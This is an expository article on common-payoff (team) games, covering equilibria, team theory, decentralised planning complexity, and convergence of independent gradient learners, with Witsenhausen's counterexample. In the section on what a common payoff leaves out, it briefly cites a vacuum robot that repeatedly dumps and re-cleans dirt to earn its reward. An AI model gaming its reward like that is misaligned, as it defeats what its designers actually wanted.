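# Common-payoff games and whether independent learners reach the team optimum

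## Games in which every player receives the same payoff

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff at every outcome, so no player can gain at another's expense. Game theorists also call it an identical-interest game, and economists call it a team. Examples include two robots pushing one box and a group of programs trained on a shared score.

Players who all receive the same payoff have no conflict of interest. If one person chooses for the whole group, little remains to study, since that person only has to find the best joint outcome and order it. But players who choose or learn separately can settle on a worse outcome and stay there, because a player who abandons a poor convention alone may make things worse for everyone. Economists began to study such groups in the 1950s. AI researchers later adopted the same model for teams of artificial agents, which often have to learn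 without seeing what their teammates do.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) set out the standard definitions in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. A game has n players. Each player i has a set of actions, and an action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one action from each player. A payoff function uᵢ assigns player i a number for every profile. The game is common-payoff if uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for every profile a and every pair of players i and j, so a single function u gives every player's payoff.

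A mixed strategy sᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions; a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Players randomise independently of one another, so a joint strategy s has the expected payoff

EU(s) = Σₐ u(a) · s₁(a₁) · s₂(a₂) · … · sₙ(aₙ).

A player's strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give that player a higher expected payoff while the other players' strategies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy in which every player's strategy is a best response. A joint strategy is team-optimal if it gives the highest common payoff available.

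Every team-optimal strategy is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by deviating alone, the common payoff would exceed its maximum, which is impossible. Emmons and colleagues credit this "obvious point" to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972.

The converse is false, and the two-convention game is a counterexample. Two players each choose A or B. Each receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

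| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 1 |

(B, B) is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, but its payoff is only half that of (A, A). Claus and Boutilier (1998) opened *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with a game of this form and remarked that one would expect the agents to play the better equilibrium. Learning agents may not reach that equilibrium.

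The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose A. The expected payoff is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Player 1 expects 2q from choosing A and 1 − q from choosing B, so A is better exactly when q is above 1/3. When both probabilities are 1/3, neither player can improve alone, and they earn 2/3 on average, less than under either convention.

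In team theory, an equilibrium set of decision rules is called "person-by-person satisfactory", which Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, defines as one where no single agent's change would raise the team's expected payoff. Varaiya reports that every such set is optimal under suitable convexity and differentiability conditions. Roughly, the payoff has to form a single hill over everybody's decisions taken together. The two-convention game has a valley. If both players raise their probability of A together from 0 to 1, the expected payoff falls from 1 to 2/3 and then climbs to 2. Varaiya thought results of this sort "of mild interest only", but they matter a good deal more for agents that learn separately, because the valley keeps such agents at B.

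In a potential game, there is one function of the players' strategies that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. Every common-payoff game is a potential game, with the shared payoff as the function, so any theorem about potential games also applies to common-payoff games. Some games in which players receive different payoffs are potential games too.

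The price of anarchy is the ratio of the optimal payoff to the payoff at the worst equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes it as "what decentralisation costs". In the two-convention game, it is 2 if only pure equilibria are counted and 3 if the mixed one is included. The ratio doesn't measure how often players end up at the worst equilibrium, and it depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff gives no player a reason to behave differently, but it lowers the ratio for pure equilibria from 2 to 12/11.

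A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference with the stag hunt. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Hunting the stag together is payoff-dominant. But each hunter loses only 1 by deviating from it alone, for a product of 1, while each loses 2 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium, for a product of 4, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

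The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, because the two hunters get different payoffs when one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. In a two-by-two common-payoff game, payoff dominance and risk dominance cannot favor different equilibria. If the matching outcomes (A, A) and (B, B) pay a and b, with a > b, and the mismatches pay c and d, neither of them more than b, then the product of the losses from deviating is (a − c)(a − d) at (A, A) and (b − c)(b − d) at (B, B). The first product is always larger. In the two-convention game the products are 4 and 1, so (A, A) is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, although (B, B) is also an equilibrium.

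### From team theory to artificial agents

The formal study of teams goes back to Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), which presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step towards understanding other forms. Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, became the main reference. Radner (2018) describes a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information, and places the theory between the study of individual decisions and game theory.

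According to Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Marschak wanted to bring the cost of information explicitly into the theory of allocation. If communication cost nothing, an organisation could send all its information to one office and compute the best plan there. In Arrow's example, several managers each hold a stock of one resource and know only the size of their own stock. Joint production needs equal amounts of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution, and whatever a manager holds back goes to a less valuable use. With full information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the smallest stock. Without it, Arrow shows that the best rule is for each manager to contribute their whole stock up to a common ceiling, which the planner calculates beforehand from the probabilities of different stock sizes.

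Arrow's example also has a bad equilibrium. If all the other managers contribute nothing, output is zero whatever the last one does, so the last one does best to contribute nothing too. Arrow's planner avoids this equilibrium, and team theorists could ignore such cases, because the team problem as they posed it is to choose everyone's rules jointly and in advance. The bad equilibrium matters again when there is no planner.

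AI researchers extended common-payoff games to decisions made over time. Their standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of world states, sets of actions and observations for each agent, the probabilities of each next state and observation, and a single reward function that depends on the state and all the agents' actions. At each step, every agent chooses an action using only its own observations so far. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. The agents aim to maximise the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted.

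An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it observes. If one treats each complete policy as a single action, a Dec-POMDP becomes a very large common-payoff game, and everything about equilibria in such games applies to it. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) gives examples that include box-pushing robots and several spacecraft on one mission, where frequent communication is impractical or impossible. The same model describes cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which engineers train several agents by trial and error on one joint reward.

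An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the robot has to learn it, partly by watching the human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games under the name in its title. In one of its examples, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

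Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot starts out regarding every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour can conclude only that θ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the human values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though no robot were present is not, in general, part of an optimal joint policy.

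This requires the human and robot to interpret the signal in the same way. The optimal pair of policies is the best they could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a real robot would also have to deal with coordination problems, which they leave to future work.

### What a common payoff leaves out

Common-payoff games leave out conflict of interest. Groves observed in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that standard team problems involve no incentive problem because the members' interests don't conflict, whereas real employees may well pursue their own aims. Artificial agents with different owners may do the same. When payoffs differ, the best joint outcome need not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation.

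The players in an assistance game may no longer share a payoff when the robot serves more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, in which the humans' payoffs may differ widely. Impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

The second omission concerns the payoff itself. "Team-optimal" means best according to the payoff that somebody wrote down, which may be the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook vacuum robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. Its optimal policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. A team of such robots doing this in perfect coordination would be team-optimal. Assistance games remove part of this problem because the robot does not start with a fixed guess about the reward, but a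 designer still has to specify the range of rewards that the robot considers possible.

Team theory also assumes common beliefs. Varaiya calls the team's shared probability distribution over states of the world "crucial for the theory", and notes that problems arising from differing expectations cannot be formulated within the theory. The classical model therefore excludes agents that want the same thing but disagree about the facts.

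### Planners, joint-action learners and independent learners

The outcome depends heavily on how the players arrive at their strategies. In the two-convention game, a central planner who chooses everyone's actions compares four payoffs and picks (A, A). Amato points out that this approach needs much more computation as teams grow, because the number of joint actions rises exponentially with the number of agents. Many engineers therefore compromise by using all the available information during training and then letting each agent act on its own observations.

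Without a planner the agents have to learn for themselves, and Claus and Boutilier drew the distinction that researchers still use. A joint-action learner sees what its partners do. It estimates the value of every joint action and keeps a count of how often each partner has chosen each action. An independent learner sees only its own actions and rewards. After choosing action x and receiving reward r, it moves its estimate Q(x) a fraction λ of the way towards the reward:

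Q(x) ← Q(x) + λ(r − Q(x)).

In the two-convention game, a joint-action learner learns four estimates: 2, 0, 0 and 1. An independent learner has only two, one for A and one for B, and the values they settle at depend on how often the partner chooses each action. If the partner chooses A half the time, A is worth 1 on average and B 0.5, so the learner turns to A. If the partner chooses A one time in five, A is worth 0.4 and B 0.8, so the learner turns to B even though the payoff table is the same.

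When the partner is also learning, its probability of choosing A drifts, partly in response to the learner's own behaviour, so rewards from an early, exploratory phase come from a partner who no longer plays that way. Researchers therefore say that an independent learner faces a nonstationary environment. The standard proof that this kind of learning finds the true values assumes a stationary one. Garrido-Merchán states that the usual shortcut of treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen and incorrect when all the agents are changing at once during training.

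Seeing the partner's actions gives a learner only limited help in reaching the team optimum. A joint-action learner may have learned that (A, A) gives a payoff of 2, but it still chooses its action based on its estimate of what the partner will do. If it estimates that the partner chooses A one time in five, it also computes expected payoffs of 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, so it chooses B.

Ties between conventions also make coordination difficult. Claus and Boutilier consider a version in which both conventions have a payoff of 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, each action yields 5 on average, so an independent learner's estimates give it no real reason to prefer either. Chance may lead each learner toward one convention, but not necessarily the same one.

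Much of the theory concerns gradient learners, each of which repeatedly shifts its policy in the direction that most raises its own expected payoff. In the two-convention game, a gradient learner shifts towards A when its partner's probability of playing A is above 1/3 and towards B when it is below. Under fairly mild conditions, such learners reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

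### Why planning is hard even without conflict

Finding the best policies is also hard for a planner when the game is large and the agents see different things. Bernstein and colleagues compared three planning problems, each with a limited number of steps. When a single agent sees the whole state of the world, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. When a single agent has only a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. When two or more agents each have their own partial view, the problem is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the answer and only had to check it. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for such a problem, and solving it most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst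 case.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a large square grid can be filled with tiles from a given set so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the team version, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent saw. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling and −1 if they could not. The agents can guarantee 0 only if their policies encode the same complete, correct tiling, so anyone who can plan for the team can also solve the puzzle. Naming a square takes only a few binary digits, so a short description of the problem can represent an exponentially large grid. The agents' interests never conflict, and all the difficulty comes from what each agent cannot see.

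Amato counts about 2.6 × 10^23,517,968 joint policies for four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over histories ten steps long. A single agent with a partial view also has astronomically many policies, so the count alone does not explain why the team problem is harder. The single agent can reduce its history to a belief about the state of the world and pick the best action for that belief. An agent on a team must also account for what its partners will do after observations it never saw, and their best choices depend in turn on its own.

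Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) note in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that computing even a nearly optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete, so accepting slightly less than the optimum does not help in the worst case. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved the general team problem NP-hard even when play lasts only one step.

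Special structure can make planning much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of team problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP to polynomial time, including some in which the agents pursue a goal and do not affect one another's movements or observations. Communication helps less reliably. Amato explains that if messages are instant, free and noiseless, the agents should share every observation, which makes the team a single agent with a partial view. Goldman and Zilberstein, whose model penalizes messages, found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied.

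Assistance games are among the easier cases because the human's reward parameter is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both can see and tells each how to act on any private information. This produces a single-agent problem with as many hidden states as the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. The problem can still be hard, but it is exponentially easier than the general one.

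A team can have difficulty planning without risking a bad equilibrium, and vice versa. The two-convention game has no planning difficulty, so if two learners end up at B, the size of the search is not the cause.

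## Proofs that plain gradient learning reaches an equilibrium

Let V be the expected common payoff as a function of all the players' policies. Each player follows the gradient of V with respect to its own parameters, and together these gradients make up the full gradient of V. If all the players step at once with the same step size, the team takes one step of gradient ascent on V, just as a single learner controlling every player would. With small enough steps V never falls, so the team cannot cycle the way gradient learners with opposed interests can.

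In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved this for agents that estimate their gradients from experience. Each agent's estimate multiplies the shared reward by the derivative of the logarithm of its own action probabilities. The agents randomise separately, so the probability of a joint action is a product and its logarithm is a sum, and only the agent's own term remains when it differentiates. A central controller adjusting all the policies on the same data would therefore make the same updates. This holds only if the agents learn simultaneously and the controller does not correlate their choices. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the second restriction with a diet that is vodka and pickles one time in ten and milk and cereal otherwise. If one agent picks the drink and another the food, each randomising independently, they will sometimes pick vodka with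 cereal.

In the two-convention game, where the players choose A with probabilities p and q, V = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The two gradients are

∂V/∂p = 3q − 1 and ∂V/∂q = 3p − 1.

Both are zero at p = q = 1/3, the mixed equilibrium, where V is 2/3. This point is a saddle because V rises to 2/3 + 3t² if both players raise their probabilities by t, but falls to 2/3 − 3t² if one raises and the other lowers by t.

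Each step of size η multiplies the gap between p + q and 2/3 by 1 + 3η, and multiplies the difference p − q by 1 − 3η. If η is 0.1 and the players start at p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, one step takes them to 0.43 and 0.15, and the next to about 0.38 and 0.18. The difference between p and q shrinks while their sum falls from 0.60 to 0.58 to 0.55, and the players end at B, even though player 1 started well above one third. The line p + q = 2/3 divides the starting points that lead to A from those that lead to B.

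### Why stationary points are equilibria

A stationary point is a joint policy at which no small permitted change raises V to first order. The two-convention game has three of them, (A, A), (B, B) and the saddle, and all three are Nash equilibria. Every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium in any common-payoff game in which players adjust their probabilities directly, because the expected payoff V is linear in each player's own probabilities when the other players are fixed. If player i had a better strategy, V would rise at a constant rate along the straight line towards it, so even a small step along that line would raise V to first order. This is impossible at a stationary point, so no player can gain there by changing strategy alone.

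Linearity also explains why mixed equilibria tend to be saddles. V has no curvature along any single player's own probabilities, so its curvatures in the principal directions add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, V curves upward in one direction and downward in another. Zhang, Ren and Li prove matching results for games with changing states in *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021). Stationary policies and Nash equilibria again coincide. Strict equilibria, where any player who changes strategy alone does worse, are local maxima, and fully mixed equilibria are saddles.

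These results can fail for neural networks. A network's action probabilities are a nonlinear function of its weights, so V need not be linear, or even single-peaked, in one player's weights. Suppose that as player 1 increases a weight, its probability of choosing A rises to 0.6, falls to 0.5 and then rises to 1. If player 2 always chooses A, the payoff is twice that probability. A gradient learner can stop at 0.6 and earn 1.2, although player 1 could earn 2 by increasing the weight further, without any change by player 2. Peshkin and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that some local optima in parameter space are not Nash equilibria.

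Even with a softmax policy that has just one weight per action, the slope can be small far from an equilibrium. Such a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. In the two-convention game, player 1's slope with respect to the difference between its two weights is p(1 − p)(3q − 1). If p is 0.001 and q is 0.999, the players miscoordinate almost every time, yet this slope is only about 0.002. A learner that treats a small slope as a sign of equilibrium could easily stop there.

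Softmax policies can also help. Peshkin and colleagues tested a game in which one agent first chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. As long as the second agent mixes its actions with probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, the first does best to choose the safe branch, and then the second agent's actions don't affect the payoff. This creates a range of poor equilibria where learners that adjust probabilities directly can stop. A softmax learner always gives the risky branch some probability, so the second agent always has a slight incentive to commit to one action. In a sample run, the agents first moved toward a poor equilibrium and then away from it. The average payoff over ten runs ended very close to 10.

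### Why gradient learners avoid saddles

The saddle in the two-convention game is an equilibrium, so a theorem that guarantees only an equilibrium does not rule out ending there. However, only starting points exactly on the line p + q = 2/3 lead to the saddle. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. For a learner climbing V, a strict saddle is a point where the gradient is zero and V curves upward in at least one direction. If the gradient does not change too abruptly and the step is small enough, the starting points that lead to strict saddles have zero total volume, so a learner that starts at random has zero probability of picking one.

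The proof has two parts. First, near a strict saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the line in the square. Second, if the step size is small, tracing this surface back through any number of updates never produces a region with volume.

Lee and colleagues assume a space without boundaries, but probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. A learner that clips negative probabilities to 0 maps many points to one, so the second step of the proof fails. A check by hand shows that clipping does not change the conclusion in the two-convention game, but the theorem does not cover every projected learner.

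*First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019), a sequel with the same title, extends the result to steps that shrink over time, provided they do not shrink too fast. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) extends it to players with noisy gradient estimates, provided the noise does not push them onto the saddle's own surface. Such learners therefore miss some Nash equilibria even in potential games. This mostly helps a team, because a strict saddle is never the best outcome.

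Gradient learning that eventually avoids a saddle can still be slow to leave it. If p + q starts 0.001 above 2/3 and η is 0.1, the gap takes about 24 steps to reach 0.5, and each tenfold reduction in the starting gap adds about nine more. Larger problems can be slower. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) shows that, with suitable random perturbations, the number of steps needed to escape grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters.

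### Extending the proof to changing states

Most artificial agents act repeatedly in a world that their actions change. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, carry the argument over to this setting. All the agents see the current state, and each agent's policy assigns action probabilities to every state. Let Vᵢ(s, π) be agent i's expected discounted reward when play starts in state s and the agents use joint policy π. The game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ satisfies

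Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s, every pair of policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ for that agent, and every choice π₋ᵢ of policies for the others. If all the agents receive the same reward, their common value serves as Φ, so every fully observed team belongs to this class. Some games that merely look cooperative do not.

The earlier proof needs an agent's value to be linear in its own probabilities, which fails when the agent's policy changes which states come next. Leonardos and colleagues replace linearity with gradient dominance, a property that earlier work had established for a single agent. The agent's value function may be curved, but the value it could gain by switching to its best policy is at most a constant times the best first-order improvement available. A single agent that can't gain from a small change therefore can't gain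 from a large one. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem, so at a stationary point of Φ every agent is playing a best response.

Gradient dominance holds for each agent separately, not for the team as a whole. If it held for the team, every stationary point would be team-optimal, but the two-convention game, a Markov potential game with one state, has a stationary point that is not.

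The rest is bookkeeping. Separate gradient steps amount to one step on Φ, even after each agent projects its numbers back to valid probabilities. Each step raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the step. Φ has a ceiling, so the agents cannot take long steps forever, and a short step means that the policy is nearly stationary. An ε-equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone. With exact gradients, the agents reach one within

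T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

steps. Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any agent has, γ the discount factor, and Φₘₐₓ a bound on the potential. D measures how much more often some policy visits a state than the starting distribution does. The count grows in proportion to the number of agents, not exponentially, and Zhang, Ren and Li obtain the same kind of scaling.

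T is a poor forecast of training time. With two agents, two states, two actions each, a discount factor of 0.9, an ε of 0.1, and both D and Φₘₐₓ set to 1, the formula gives more than a billion steps. Leonardos and colleagues ran an experiment with eight agents choosing among four locations, using a step size roughly ten thousand times larger than the theorem permits. Every run they report at that step size converged, but runs with a step size ten times larger did not converge consistently.

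Agents that estimate gradients from sampled play need on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps and must choose actions at random a small fraction of the time. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 with exact gradients and by 64 with samples. In both cases, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of the first T policies, not necessarily the last, is an ε-equilibrium. With samples, this guarantee holds only on average over the sampling. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether most starting points lead to deterministic equilibria, as researchers had already shown for some learning rules in one-state potential games.

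### Natural gradients, softmax policies and large state spaces

Plain gradient steps are slow when a policy gives an action very little probability, and a natural gradient rescales the step to correct for this. In the two-convention game with softmax policies, it removes the factor p(1 − p), so player 1's weight difference changes in proportion to 3q − 1 however small p is. Equivalently, each agent multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of a multiple of that action's advantage over the agent's average payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

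Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, prove that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium under this rule with a constant step size. This is stronger than a guarantee about some policy reached during learning, but they give no convergence rate. The step size must be small, because the same rule can behave chaotically with large steps even in one-state potential games. In their tests on routing and congestion games, natural gradients converged faster than plain ones.

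Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, study plain gradient learning with softmax policies. Their proof that the limit is an equilibrium assumes that the weights converge. This assumption holds if the stationary points are isolated from one another, which they say Fox and colleagues originally assumed as well. The poor equilibria in the safe-branch game violate this condition because they form a continuous range. To obtain a convergence rate, Chen and colleagues add a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The penalty keeps the learners off the flat regions, and the number of steps they need to reach an ε-equilibrium is then on the order of 1/ε². Without such a penalty, softmax learning can take exponential time even for a single agent.

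Having very many states can also slow learning, because an agent's gradient in each state is proportional to how often play visits that state, so agents learn slowly in rare states. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, drop the visiting frequency from the update and have each agent move directly towards the actions with higher estimated long-run value. Their bound is still of order 1/ε², but it no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. When the agents learn from samples and represent values as weighted sums of given features, the bound is of order 1/ε⁵, even with infinitely many states. Another of their algorithms finds approximate equilibria in both common-reward games and two-player games of pure conflict, without the players knowing which kind they are in.

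### Learning when each agent sees only part of the state

The theorems above assume that every agent sees the whole state, which agents in most real teams cannot do. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, instead assume that each agent has its own hidden state, which only its own actions affect, and receives noisy observations of that state alone. The agents interact only through their rewards, which may be identical.

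An agent in this position might need its entire history to act well. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that old information fades, so that each new observation multiplies the difference between any two prior beliefs by at most 1 − ρ. An agent can then act on its last m observations and actions, with an error of at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m − 1) over H steps of play. In this shortened game, when an agent changes policy, its gain equals the change in one common function up to a small error, which makes the game almost a potential game.

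Each of their agents estimates the value of its actions from its own experience and shifts a fraction of its probability to the action that looks best, rather than taking gradient steps. With high probability, the agents find an ε-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than any fixed power of the problem's size and does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The proof assumes that every observation has some minimum probability in every state and that the agents visit the relevant histories often enough. The result is consistent with the hardness of planning for partially informed teams, because the equilibrium the agents find is not necessarily the optimum.

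Other researchers study games that are only approximately potential games from the start. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), for example, concerns Nash regret in such games. Nash regret is the most any player could have gained by deviating in a round, averaged over all rounds.

### How bad the equilibrium can be

None of these theorems implies that the equilibrium is good. If we lower the payoff at (B, B) in the two-convention game from 1 to a small positive number δ, (B, B) is still a strict equilibrium and a local maximum, and gradient learners that start close enough to it still end there. Faster convergence only brings them to the same poor outcome sooner. The optimal payoff is 2/δ times as large, and this ratio grows without bound as δ shrinks. A convergence proof doesn't show how often learners start that close to (B, B), which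 has to be calculated separately.

Chen and colleagues do bound the loss for one class of games. They call a game (α, β)-smooth if, for any joint policies π and π*,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ αV(π*) − βV(π),

where V without a subscript is the sum of all the agents' values. On the left, each agent switches to its part of π* alone, while the others keep to π. Let π be an equilibrium and π* the optimum. No agent gains by switching alone, so V(π) is at least as large as the left-hand side, and rearranging gives V(π) ≥ αV(π*)/(1 + β). The price of anarchy is then at most (1 + β)/α. (Chen and colleagues define the ratio the other way up, as the achieved value over the optimal one.)

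The bound is useful where one agent's behaviour has a limited effect on what the others can earn. In convention games, that effect is large. Let π be (B, B), with payoff δ, and let π* be (A, A). An agent that switches alone earns 0, so the left-hand side is 0, and smoothness requires β to be at least 2α/δ. The guaranteed fraction of the optimum is then below δ/2, which is the fraction that (B, B) achieves, so the bound does not rule out (B, B).

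Chen and colleagues also compared learning rules on a common-reward coordination task with two, three and five agents. Natural gradients reached a higher fraction of the optimal value than plain gradients with softmax policies. The convergence theorems do not predict this difference.

### Teams for which the gradient finds the optimum

If a common-payoff game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is team-optimal, so learners that converge to an equilibrium reach the team optimum. This happens, for example, when the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on a single player's action and every player has a unique best action.

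Radner's theorem covers teams whose members' decisions do interact. The team must be static, meaning that nobody's action affects what anybody else observes. Actions must be real numbers or lists of them, and the payoff must be concave and differentiable in all the actions jointly. Under a further technical condition, any stationary set of decision rules is team-optimal. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes this as the first result to link stationarity with team optimality, and notes that the technical condition fails in some applications. Krainak and others later found weaker conditions. According to *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016), the optimum is also unique if the payoff is strictly concave.

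Two sets of decision rules can be averaged by having each member respond to each observation with the average of the two actions the rules prescribe. Because the team is static, this doesn't change what the members observe. The payoff is concave in the actions, so in every state of the world the averaged rules earn at least the average of the two original payoffs. The expected payoff is therefore concave in the rules, and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

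For example, suppose two controllers each read a meter. The readings are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The controllers want their two actions to add up to the sum of the readings, and the team loses the squared shortfall plus the square of each action. If controller i multiplies its own reading by a gain kᵢ, the expected payoff is

−(1 − k₁)² − (1 − k₂)² − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) − k₁² − k₂².

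The first controller's slope is 3 − 4k₁ − k₂, and the second's is 3 − k₁ − 4k₂. Both slopes are zero only at k₁ = k₂ = 0.6, and gradient learners with small steps converge to this point from any starting gains. There, neither controller could improve alone even with a nonlinear rule, so by Radner's theorem no pair of rules, linear or nonlinear, does better.

The payoff conditions, concavity and differentiability, both matter. The payoff in the two-convention game is not concave, because it has a valley. The payoff of Arrow's managers is concave, but it is not differentiable where their contributions are equal, and this kink makes their bad equilibrium possible.

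Some teams that act over time also have an objective with a single peak. Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, study players who each steer their own randomly drifting state, see only that state, and pay costs quadratic in their own control and in everyone's states. If every pair of players affects each other's costs symmetrically, the game has a potential. Plank and Zhang assume that this potential is convex and prove that gradient learners converge to its minimum. The number of steps needed grows logarithmically with the required accuracy and linearly with the number of players. Their players have separate costs, but a team that took the potential as its common cost would have the same gradients, so its members would reach the team optimum. If the influences are asymmetric, the learners reach only an approximate equilibrium,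 with an error proportional to the asymmetry.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In Plank and Zhang's model, as in Radner's, no player can change what another player observes. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how important this condition is, using a problem with only two controllers, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise. In one version, a number x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x₀ and moves it to x₁, at a cost of 0.04(x₁ − x₀)². The second controller sees x₁ plus noise with standard deviation 1 and makes a guess u₂ of x₁. The squared error (x₁ − u₂)² adds to the team's cost.

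With linear rules, the first controller sets x₁ = λx₀ and the second multiplies its observation by g. If either controller uses a linear rule, the other's best response among all rules is also linear. Solving the two best-response conditions together gives an equilibrium with λ and g both about 0.96. The first controller leaves the number almost unchanged and the second estimates it from a noisy observation, at a total expected cost of 0.96. In a second equilibrium, λ and g are both about 0.04. The first controller incurs a cost to move the number close to zero, which leaves the second almost nothing to estimate, and the total expected cost is again 0.96. Gradient learners that adjust only λ and g can settle at either equilibrium.

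Suppose the first controller instead moves x₀ to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative, which costs about 0.404 on average. The second controller guesses 5 or −5 from the sign of its observation, and noise makes this guess wrong fewer than three times in ten million. The total cost is therefore still about 0.404, less than half the cost of either linear equilibrium. Neither controller can find this improvement alone, because each change helps only if the other controller changes too.

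As in the meter example, the cost is quadratic and convex in the actions, but here it is not convex in the rules. Changing the first controller's rule also changes what the second one sees, so averaging two sets of rules no longer averages the second controller's actions. The first controller's action now also serves as a signal to the second, and different ways of signalling are different conventions.

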